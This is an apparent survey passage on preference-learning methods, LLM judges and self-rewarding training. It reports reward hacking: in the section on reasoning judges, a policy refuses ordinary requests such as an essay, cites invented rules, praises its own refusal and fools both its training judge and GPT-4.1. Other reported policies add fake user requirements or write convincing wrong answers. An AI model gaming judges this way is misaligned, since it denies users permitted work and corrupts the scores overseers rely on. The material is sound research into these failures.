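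With hard labels, IPO's finite target is the same for every pair, so, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out, IPO pushes too hard on near-ties and too weakly on clear cases. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can also fit a pair perfectly and still leave the worse answer more probable, because the target is relative to the reference model. For example, at $\tau = 0.1$, if the reference model favours the worse answer by 400 to 1, a model that fits the pair perfectly still favours it by 2.7 to 1.

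Tests comparing IPO with DPO on language models give mixed results. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization*, the model trained with IPO beat PaLM 2's own responses in 91% of comparisons on a helpfulness dataset, against 86% for the model trained with DPO. On a dataset of everyday plans, the IPO model won 56% of comparisons and the DPO model won 83%. PaLM 2 supplied both the training labels and these grades.

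In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a different model as the grader and labelled fresh answers throughout training. IPO and DPO scored within about two points of each other on summaries and harmlessness, but on helpfulness IPO beat the starting model in 80% of comparisons and DPO did so in 90%. Both methods used a penalty of 0.1, but the penalty is scaled differently in each, which may explain part of the difference. IPO keeps the penalty effective, but a developer still has to find the right strength for each task.

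### The early case: Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues had already seen overtraining in 2022, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Their judge compared two replies to a harmful prompt under one of 16 written principles, such as choosing the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". They trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, then trained the policy against the reward model.

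Policies that trained for too long became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to those prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy firmly rejected the idea, then assured the questioner of their worth and offered to listen if they wanted to talk more. A judge might reasonably prefer a reply with a kind closing line in a single comparison, but the policy had learned to add one almost regardless of the question.

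Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones when the judge answered directly. They suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, roughly matching how often it was right. When the judge reasoned first, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Clamping the labels between 20% and 80% helped slightly. A range of 40% to 60% helped more, and Bai and colleagues used it for their main results.

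The log-odds formula may explain this, since a ceiling of 80% limits the score gap on a labelled pair to 1.39 and a ceiling of 60% limits it to 0.41. If reasoning has pushed almost every label to an extreme, the 60% ceiling turns nearly all of them into 0.4 or 0.6. The labels then show which answer won but not by how much, and their confidence is only 60% even if the judge is right 90% of the time. Clamping therefore restrains training without making the labels better calibrated. In DPO, it would have nearly the same effect as switching to IPO, except that the target for almost every pair would be $0.41/\beta$ instead of IPO's $0.5/\tau$.

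Bai and colleagues also changed what the judge preferred. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive replies, which seemed to improve the policy's behaviour. Drawing one of the 16 principles at random for each comparison gave a more robust reward model than using a single principle throughout. They judged most of these improvements by reading the outputs and give no figures for their size.

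### Later tests of soft labels

A developer can get a soft label by averaging repeated verdicts, asking the judge for a number, or reading the probabilities of its possible verdicts, as *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) explains. Wang and colleagues found that the average of the judge's probabilities agreed better with human preferences than its single most likely verdict did in 92 of 120 cases, but they did not train a policy on the results.

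Because the labels on popular datasets were so extreme, *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* built new pairs of closer quality. It then trained a small PaLM 2 policy with hard labels, ordinary soft labels, and a variant that multiplies the log-ratio in the DPO loss by $2p-1$. The variant ignores exact ties and gives more weight to confident labels. The table shows how often each policy's plans beat those of two stronger models, as graded by the large PaLM 2.

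| Training labels | Wins against PaLM 2 | Wins against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 83% | 66% |
| Ordinary soft | 76% | 36% |
| Soft, weighted by $2p-1$ | 85% | 72% |

Ordinary soft labels did worst here, although Bai and colleagues had found them much better than hard labels. One explanation in the paper is that matching the judge's probabilities is a different goal from writing the answers it rates highest. A policy trained on hard labels predicted the judge's preferences with 94% accuracy on pairs like those in training, but only 62% on pairs that included GPT-4's answers, a clear sign of overfitting. Ordinary soft labels gave the best predictions on average, but the judge rated the resulting plans lower.

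The same judge supplied the labels and graded the results, so the experiment favoured the policies that optimised hardest for that judge's preferences. It cannot show whether limiting the gap with ordinary soft labels would have protected quality by an independent standard. The weighted version also sets no finite target for the gap. For any label above 0.5, its loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so on uncertain pairs the weighting slows the gap's growth but doesn't stop it.

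Some developers discard uncertain pairs instead. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), the judge labelled 382 pairs twice, and the researchers kept the 307 on which its verdicts agreed as hard labels for DPO. This removes many near-ties, but it treats every remaining preference as certain and discards useful information. Wang and colleagues had a small judge answer "better", "worse" or "equal" for pairs shown in both orders. Averaging its probabilities before choosing gave 73% accuracy, compared with 57% from combining only the two final verdicts.

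### Scores in place of preferences

A judge can also score each answer separately instead of choosing between two. He and colleagues tested ten judges both ways on human-labelled summaries and conversations. In every comparison, scores from 1 to 10 agreed with the human labels more often than direct choices did. GPT-4's scores agreed 76% of the time on summaries and 79% on harmlessness, compared with 73% and 56% for its direct choices. Position bias may explain part of the difference. The judges agreed with people 69% of the time when the answer people preferred came second, and 63% when it came first.

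In training, the benefit of scores depended on the method. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with a 72-billion-parameter judge from the same family, and GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The model trained on preferences with DPO won 78% of comparisons on summaries, 90% on helpfulness and 84% on harmlessness. Training on scores with RLOO, a policy-gradient method similar to GRPO, did about as well, at 80%, 88% and 85%. PPO, which also used scores, did worse, at 66%, 73% and 82%. Their own method, direct advantage regression, did best on all three tasks, at 98%, 93% and 86%. It trains the model to imitate its own answers, gives more weight to those that score above the average for their prompt, and penalises drift from both the starting model and the model's current version.

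On the helpfulness prompts, answers averaged 379 characters after RLOO and 362 after direct advantage regression, compared with 654 after DPO. Because the training method changed along with the labels, the experiment doesn't show how much of any difference came from the scores. A 1-to-10 scale limits the possible score gap, which keeps the KL penalty effective. But scores that cluster at one value provide little training signal, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) warns.

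In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested whether better-calibrated scores produce a better policy. They work for FuturixAI, which built the judge they were testing. The judge estimates the probability that a maths solution is correct, and they adjusted its estimates using 1,024 labelled answers from other models. They compared it with a second judge that was based on the same 27-billion-parameter model and adjusted in the same way, but they read that judge's probabilities from its ordinary word predictions.

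FuturixAI's judge was better calibrated than the other on answers the policy wrote during training, with an average gap between estimated and actual accuracy of 0.074, compared with 0.141. The policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, rose from 72.2% on a standard maths test to 76.8% with FuturixAI's judge and 75.5% with the other. The 1.3-point difference was within the noise of a single run. It may have been small partly because the sampled answers in 57% of groups were all right or all wrong, which left little to learn from either judge's ranking.

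### Why calibration leaves a consistent bias intact

Calibrated labels stop training from treating a slight preference as a certainty, but the preference can still be wrong. Suppose a judge gives its preferred answer a probability of 80% on every pair, and prefers the longer answer three times out of four. It is right 75% of the time when it picks the longer answer and 95% of the time when it picks the shorter one. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so its labels are perfectly calibrated. Yet they give the longer answer an average probability of 65%, when it is better in only 57.5% of pairs. To correct this, the developer would have to suspect a length bias and check the two kinds of pair separately.

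A model's calibration can also worsen with further training or on harder problems. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that DPO and reinforcement learning made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's confidence less reliable, while supervised training on the same data kept it well calibrated. This may be one reason Bai and colleagues got usable probabilities from a judge that had only been pretrained. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their judge's calibration adjustment on problems of mixed difficulty. When they then trained only on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were.

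Their judge was also overconfident about code. Of the programs it rated above 0.9 before adjustment, only 74% were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the judge reading programs without running them, which means it can miss edge cases that hidden tests would catch. Refitting the adjustment on 100 labelled programs reduced the average calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. But the adjustment doesn't change the order of the judge's estimates, so a faulty program rated above a working one will still be rated above it afterwards.

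## How does a model learn to fool a judge that never changes?

A policy can learn to exploit a judge from its scores alone. GRPO makes answers that score above their group's average more probable. If one of those answers contains something the judge overrates, training reinforces that feature along with the rest of the answer. The policy then writes more answers with that feature, and the judge overrates it just as much a thousand steps later because the judge's weights are frozen.

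The overrating can be slight. The size of the push depends on an answer's advantage, which is usually its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose seven of eight answers score exactly 6. The eighth gets an advantage of about 2.5 whether it scores 8 or 6.1, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gap. So when the answers in a group are otherwise alike, a slight bias in the judge pushes the policy as hard as a large difference in quality.

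The policy also has to produce an exploit before training can reinforce it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) planted several known exploits in a small policy's earlier training data, because it almost never produced them otherwise. They multiplied how often the policy produced each exploit by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of their main runs where the policy came to exploit the judge, it began with the exploit that had the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that exploit in only six. All 12 runs used hard maths problems, on which an accepted exploit was often the only answer in its group to earn a reward. In a group of eight, an accepted answer has an advantage of 2.5 if the judge rejects the other seven, but only 0.35 if it accepts six of them.

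### An experiment with a stronger judge as the standard

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed this process for up to 1,200 training steps on a broad mix of chatbot requests. As in the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, one large model, here GPT-OSS-120B, both supplied the labels and served as the gold standard. This open OpenAI model, which reasons before it answers, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict those scores.

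There were two kinds of judge. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and score (distillation), then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to GPT-OSS-120B's. The reinforcement learning mainly corrected their formatting, as 5–10% of their outputs had been malformed.

The researchers froze each judge and used it to train instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO. The judge scored each answer as the policy generated it, so the labels always applied to the current policy's answers. At intervals, both the training judge and GPT-OSS-120B scored the policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. Preliminary runs had produced attempts to manipulate the judge, so the researchers instructed it to mark down any answer crafted to obtain a high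 score.

Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge had learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two models' scores for the same answer, and $D_e$ is the difference expected if the scores were paired at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The paper multiplies alpha by 100, so an agreement of 88 means the average squared difference is 12% of what chance would produce.

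### Judges that score without reasoning

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from those judges, even on held-out prompts. The scores from GPT-OSS-120B, however, rose at first and then fell, and by the end of training every policy was badly overoptimised. With larger judges, these scores peaked higher and declined later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent overoptimisation.

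Two common remedies also failed with this largest judge. Liu and colleagues added a KL penalty to the Llama policy's training at four strengths between 0.001 and 0.1, but the policy exploited the judge at every strength. They also had GPT-OSS-120B write a rubric for each request, and the judge used these rubrics in its own training and when scoring the policy. The rubrics raised the judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from 87.8 to 89.7, but GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the policies still fell.

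Judge size helped more in a shorter experiment on school maths. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies in 12 pairings with frozen judges that answered yes or no without reasoning. He scored how far each judge was fooled, from 0 if it accepted no more wrong answers than at the start to 1 if it accepted all of them. With the smaller policy, Qwen2.5 judges of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters scored 0.98, 0.82 and 0.37 respectively. But scores varied widely between model families among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with Llama at 0.67 and OLMo-2 at 0.85. Wang trained for only 150 to 250 steps, so his larger judges may have had less time to fail than those of Liu and colleagues.

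### Judges that reason first

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also came close to the maximum score from those judges. This time, the scores from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising too, slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who saw only these curves would conclude that reasoning had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then read 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy in all of them. The policy refused an ordinary request, invented a rule that forbade that request, and praised its own refusal as correct. It also made the answer appear to end before the praise began.

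One user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful. The policy refused, citing an invented rule. In its reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B took the rule to be real, concluded that it forbade the essay and made refusing right, found nothing manipulative in the answer, and gave it a 9. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions several times, adding rules aimed at this strategy, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect it.

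The strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. On 250 creative writing prompts, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the baseline, the Llama policy scored 89.6% after the benchmark's correction for style. DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2%, Gemini 2.5 85.2%, and a Llama-based model with 70 billion parameters 36.4%. On 500 hard prompts, which include maths and software engineering, the policy scored 39.1% against a stronger baseline, o3-mini. The two Qwen policies did not match these results, and Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting models.

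A judge that compares answers instead of scoring them was no safer. Liu and colleagues trained another Llama policy with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge, using each answer's win rate against the other seven in its group as the reward. The extra comparisons made training about six times slower. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, level with OpenAI's o3 on the latter. It had learned to add requirements to the user's request that its own answer already met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own and therefore favour the answer.

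GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both date from 2025, so these results don't show whether current models would accept the same answers.

### Why a high gold-standard score did not mean good answers

Let $Q$ be an answer's true quality, $G$ its score from GPT-OSS-120B and $J$ its score from the smaller judge used in training. The training score then has three parts:

$$J = Q + (G - Q) + (J - G)$$

The last part, $J - G$, is the smaller judge's error in copying GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers can measure because they have both scores. The middle part, $G - Q$, is GPT-OSS-120B's own error, and measuring it requires another source of truth.

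Suppose a worthless answer deserves 0. If a non-reasoning judge gives it 9 and GPT-OSS-120B gives it 2, the 7-point gap reveals the problem. If a reasoning judge and GPT-OSS-120B both give it 9, there is no gap, even though both scores are 9 points too high. Gold-standard scores fell with non-reasoning judges because the policies exploited errors those judges made in copying GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B also overrated the refusals, so its scores rose.

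Fresh labels from GPT-OSS-120B could therefore correct only the copying errors. GPT-OSS-120B would give the refusals high scores, and retraining the judge on those labels would reinforce that mistake.

Liu and colleagues discovered the refusals by reading the answers, not from any score. They did not have people rate the answers at each stage of training, so it is unclear how much of the slower rise before step 700 was real improvement. The sudden acceleration suggests that the policies learned the strategy around then, as Liu and colleagues also suspect.

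### Similar agreement, different training

A judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of answers did not predict whether GPT-OSS-120B's scores would favour that judge after training. The table compares several of the trained judges.

| Training judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
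| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 14-billion-parameter judge that answered directly was only 1.5 points behind the best reasoning judge, and with rubrics it was slightly ahead. It also agreed with GPT-OSS-120B more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did. Yet policies trained with either distilled judge ended with high gold-standard scores, while those trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge did not.

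Reasoning before scoring does not by itself explain the difference. Liu and colleagues trained two judges with reinforcement learning only, rewarding them for matching GPT-OSS-120B's scores without showing them its reasoning. These judges also reasoned before scoring, and the smaller one's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B was within a point of its distilled counterpart's. But the policies trained with these judges got high scores only from the judges used in training.

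A smaller judge trained only on scores can probably match GPT-OSS-120B's scores without following the same reasoning. The two judges mostly agree on ordinary answers, but they diverge on the unusual answers that a policy discovers during training, and the policy learns exploits that work on the smaller judge but not on GPT-OSS-120B. A distilled judge follows GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning more closely and resists those exploits, so the policy has to find ones that work on both.

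The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning at each of its three effort settings. To make the comparison fairer, they kept low-effort and medium-effort examples only if the score matched the high-effort score.

| Effort | Average length of reasoning (tokens) | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
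| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high scores from it sooner than policies trained with the medium-effort judge did, and their scores from GPT-OSS-120B then fell further. The medium-effort judge produced stronger policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they were weaker than those trained with the high-effort judge. Because agreement rises with effort, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of better imitation.

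Distillation also works only if the judge is large enough. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, gold-standard scores peaked higher than with the non-reasoning judge and then fell, though less sharply. An original 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, used as a reasoning judge without training on GPT-OSS-120B's labels, produced only limited improvement in gold-standard scores.

High effort takes a lot of compute. The researchers used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run its reasoning judge, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. This produced a more faithful copy of GPT-OSS-120B, but also a policy that refused to write essays.

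### What accuracy on a fixed test leaves out

Developers usually choose a judge by testing it on a fixed collection of labelled answers, but training applies it only to what the current policy writes, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 examples from the same collection used to train the judges. If an exploit appears in one ordinary answer in a thousand, a test of that size would contain no instance of it about 48% of the time, and a single instance would barely change the result. But after enough training, the exploit could appear in almost every answer.

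A fixed test is more useful when the policy doesn't change. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested 113 reward models on its benchmark, then used each one to pick the best of 16 answers from an unchanged model. Benchmark scores correlated with the quality of the chosen answers at 0.87. Choosing from 16 answers moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of only 1.8, by the formula Gao and colleagues used.

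The relationship largely disappeared when the researchers used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they came from a different base model than the policy. *RewardBench 2* concludes that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

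Improving a judge's accuracy can make it easier to exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check maths answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. It then recognised 62% of correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%. But a policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned checker and reached a best average of 55.6% on maths tests, compared with 57.3% for a policy trained with the original model. In separate tests, checkers that wrote out their reasoning were easier to fool with meaningless answers than checkers that gave a verdict directly.

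A less accurate judge can also train a better policy. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* had GPT-OSS-20B rate each criterion in a rubric from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false. The judge's accuracy fell in all four settings tested, yet the policies did better in seven of eight comparisons. The finer scale produced fewer ties, which gave GRPO more to learn from.

In 12 of 16 settings, policies did best when the judge gave its verdict before its critique. The advantage was clearest with a weak judge of 3 billion parameters. A weak judge may make a mistake in its critique and then base a wrong verdict on it. These were brief critiques, not reasoning distilled from a stronger model, so the result doesn't contradict the benefit Liu and colleagues found. But GPT-OSS-120B graded these policies too, and the refusals show that its approval can be misleading.

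A judge's reasons may be a better guide than its verdicts to how well a model trained on its labels will perform. In *R-Align* (2026), Lai, Huang and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 policy separately with two reasoning judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Each judge's scores for the policy it trained rose steadily, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

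The researchers then checked how often each judge had picked the right answer for the wrong reason, for example by praising an answer's bullet points when its empathy made it better. Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference reasons and decided whether the judge's reasons matched them. Depending on the benchmark, the reasons for correct verdicts did not match in 20–40% of cases for Qwen3-14B, 37–62% for RRM-32B, and 16–41% for GPT-OSS-120B, the gold standard in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

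Across a small set of judges, accuracy correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.38) with the average performance of the policies they trained. How often a judge got both the verdict and the reasons right correlated much more strongly (0.92 to 0.96). Lai and colleagues also found that rewarding a 14-billion-parameter judge only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons rose from 40% to 47%. Rewarding it only when both the verdict and the reasons were right raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered the share with wrong reasons to 29%.

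The policy trained with this last judge had the best average across eight tests, 61.7, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the judge rewarded on verdicts alone and 53.9 before training. All of its gains came from three tests of general conversation, while its scores in maths, science, coding and precise instruction following fell slightly. One of the three conversation tests was Arena-Hard-V2, where a policy can score well by deceiving the judge, so some of the improvement may not be real.

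## What happens when the model judges itself?

The judges in the previous section stayed frozen, but a model that judges its own answers changes as a judge with every update. Its judging may improve along with its writing, which would make each round's labels better than the last. But if the model has learned something false, it may repeat it in an answer and then mark that answer correct.

### Self-rewarding training

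In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues tested whether the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 could improve by training on its own labels. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer out of 5 three times, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a preference pair for DPO. The paper counts the initial fine-tuning as the first of its three iterations, so only two rounds used self-judged labels.

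| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| After one self-judged round | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| After two self-judged rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The model became a better judge even though the training pairs it made contained no examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues think this happened because the model became better at following instructions in general.

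GPT-4 decided which answers won, and the average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds, which may explain part of the gain. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote which, and found the same order of improvement. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Another company's model, Claude 2, provided some outside supervision by comparing successive checkpoints to decide when each round should stop. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off eventually and left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own judging.

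### What happened in later rounds

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a third self-judged round on two smaller models that had already been through DPO. As a baseline, they had each model grade its own answers with the same 5-point prompt. Their method, DICE, replaces the written grade with the score implied by DPO, which is how much more probable the policy makes an answer than its reference model does. DICE also penalises length and mixes in some of the original preference data.

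The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. The rates include a statistical correction for answer length.

| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, written grades | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| Zephyr-7B, written grades | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, DICE | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
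| Zephyr-7B, DICE | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |

With written grades, the Llama model finished below its starting point. DICE brought larger gains, but most of them disappeared in the third round. Chen and colleagues used the same prompts in every round and suspect that this contributed to the fall. If so, new prompts would help, but the experiment cannot separate overfitting to the prompts from worsening labels.

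The failure is easier to identify when the correct answers are known. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward depended on its own answers to questions about its solutions. The researchers kept training long after accuracy had stopped improving. Accuracy then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that got a "Yes" from the judge. Its reasoning became formulaic and disconnected from the problems. Giving the judge the correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

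### Training the judging skill too

Yuan and colleagues' model became a better judge only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains judging directly by having the model judge its own judgments. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and grades each one 11 times. It then takes the answer whose grades vary most, compares the written judgments of that answer in pairs, and picks the one it considers more accurate in each pair. The best and worst judgments form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs and the usual pairs of answers.

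Over four rounds, this raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.9% to 39.4%. Ordinary self-rewarding in the same set-up reached 35.5% and gained less than a point in its last round. Both versions controlled length when choosing pairs, by taking the shortest answer with nearly the best score as the winner and the longest with nearly the worst score as the loser.

The model also became biased when comparing judgments. It preferred the judgment that gave the higher grade 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When two judgments gave the same grade, the share of cases in which it chose the first one rose from 48% to 88%. Training on these choices raised the average grade from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judging skill only in the first two rounds.

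The final judge also agreed with GPT-4 only slightly more often than the starting model did, 57.4% of the time compared with 56.0%, on pairs where GPT-4 had a consistent preference. On pairs made of the answers each judge rated best and worst, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 64.5% of the time and the ordinary self-rewarding judge 64.4%. Better judging may have helped in earlier rounds, but given these figures, it is unlikely to explain all of the four-point advantage at the end.

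### Trusting only the preferences that last

Another approach is to find the least reliable labels and train on them less. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares the model's current ranking of its answers with the ranking its previous version would have given. If two answers are about equally good, small changes in the weights can reverse their order, so disagreement between the rankings suggests that the label is unreliable.

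The model writes five answers to each prompt, and both versions rank them by the same kind of implied score that DICE uses. The consistency rate $C$ is the share of the ten possible pairs that both versions put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The training loss then treats $C$ as a soft label:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{best} \succ \text{worst}) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\text{worst} \succ \text{best})$$

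If the two versions agree on eight pairs out of ten, the best answer gets a label of 0.8, which keeps the target score gap finite.

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on five sets of questions with known answers, four multiple choice and one of school maths. The table gives the averages for a Llama-3 model.

| Self-labelled rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
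| CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

CREAM prevented the steep decline, but its gains ended after the third round. With the weaker Llama-2, two rounds on hard labels cut average accuracy from 49.4% to 40.1%, while CREAM raised it to 50.5%. An external reward model, helped by the known answers to the training questions, raised it to 59.4%. Even with careful weighting, Llama-2's own labels therefore produced only a small part of the improvement possible with better labels.

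Consistency can reveal a near-tie, but not a bias that both versions share. In the second round, the average rate rose to 0.92, which made the labels nearly hard again, although the model's rankings were right no more than 70% of the time. In the first round, the average rate was only 0.39, and a label below 0.5 favours the answer the model ranked worst. Accuracy still rose by 1.5 points in that round, so correct self-rankings are unlikely to explain the gain.

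### More convincing wrong answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how far a model's verdicts on its own answers can diverge from the truth. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K problems and told them to return only a final answer and a short trace, with their normal reasoning switched off. This kept accuracy low on problems the models could otherwise mostly solve. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou used the correct answers only to measure the results.

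After two rounds of training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 93.8% of its own answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 71.6%. Its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. These are averages over three runs, all of which showed the same pattern. In runs of five rounds, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy barely moved.

When a model judges itself, its pass rate could rise simply because the judge becomes more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou froze the original judge and showed it wrong answers from before and after training. On a smaller set of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The later answers it accepted were shorter on average than the earlier ones it accepted, so added length does not explain the increase. These later answers were cleanly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

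A control run used the same data and DPO method but rewarded answers that matched the known answers. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 3 points. In the matching run with the judge's labels, the pass rate rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat, so the judge's labels caused the inflation.

When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no gain in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. With so few training questions, chance may decide whether the policy writes a convincing wrong answer for training to reinforce.

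### How large the gap can get

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate and $m$ its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge passes a share $1-m$ of the correct answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is

$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)f - am \;\le\; 1-a$$

The inequality holds because $f$ cannot exceed 1 and $m$ cannot be negative. The gap reaches the ceiling when the judge accepts everything.

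Before self-training, the 4-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 0.209, accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected about 3.6% of correct ones. The formula gives $0.791 \times 0.651 - 0.209 \times 0.036 = 0.507$, which matches the gap between its pass rate of 0.716 and its accuracy. More than two thirds of the final gap of 0.735 therefore existed before self-training.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
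|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B, reasoning on | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

A pass rate can never exceed 1, so no experiment could violate the bound, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The table uses accuracy before training, so it also assumes that accuracy doesn't fall. The size of each gap relative to its ceiling is more informative. It was more than 90% for the two models with reasoning off and about half for the model with reasoning on. On the factual questions, the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones, so the pass rate was below the accuracy.

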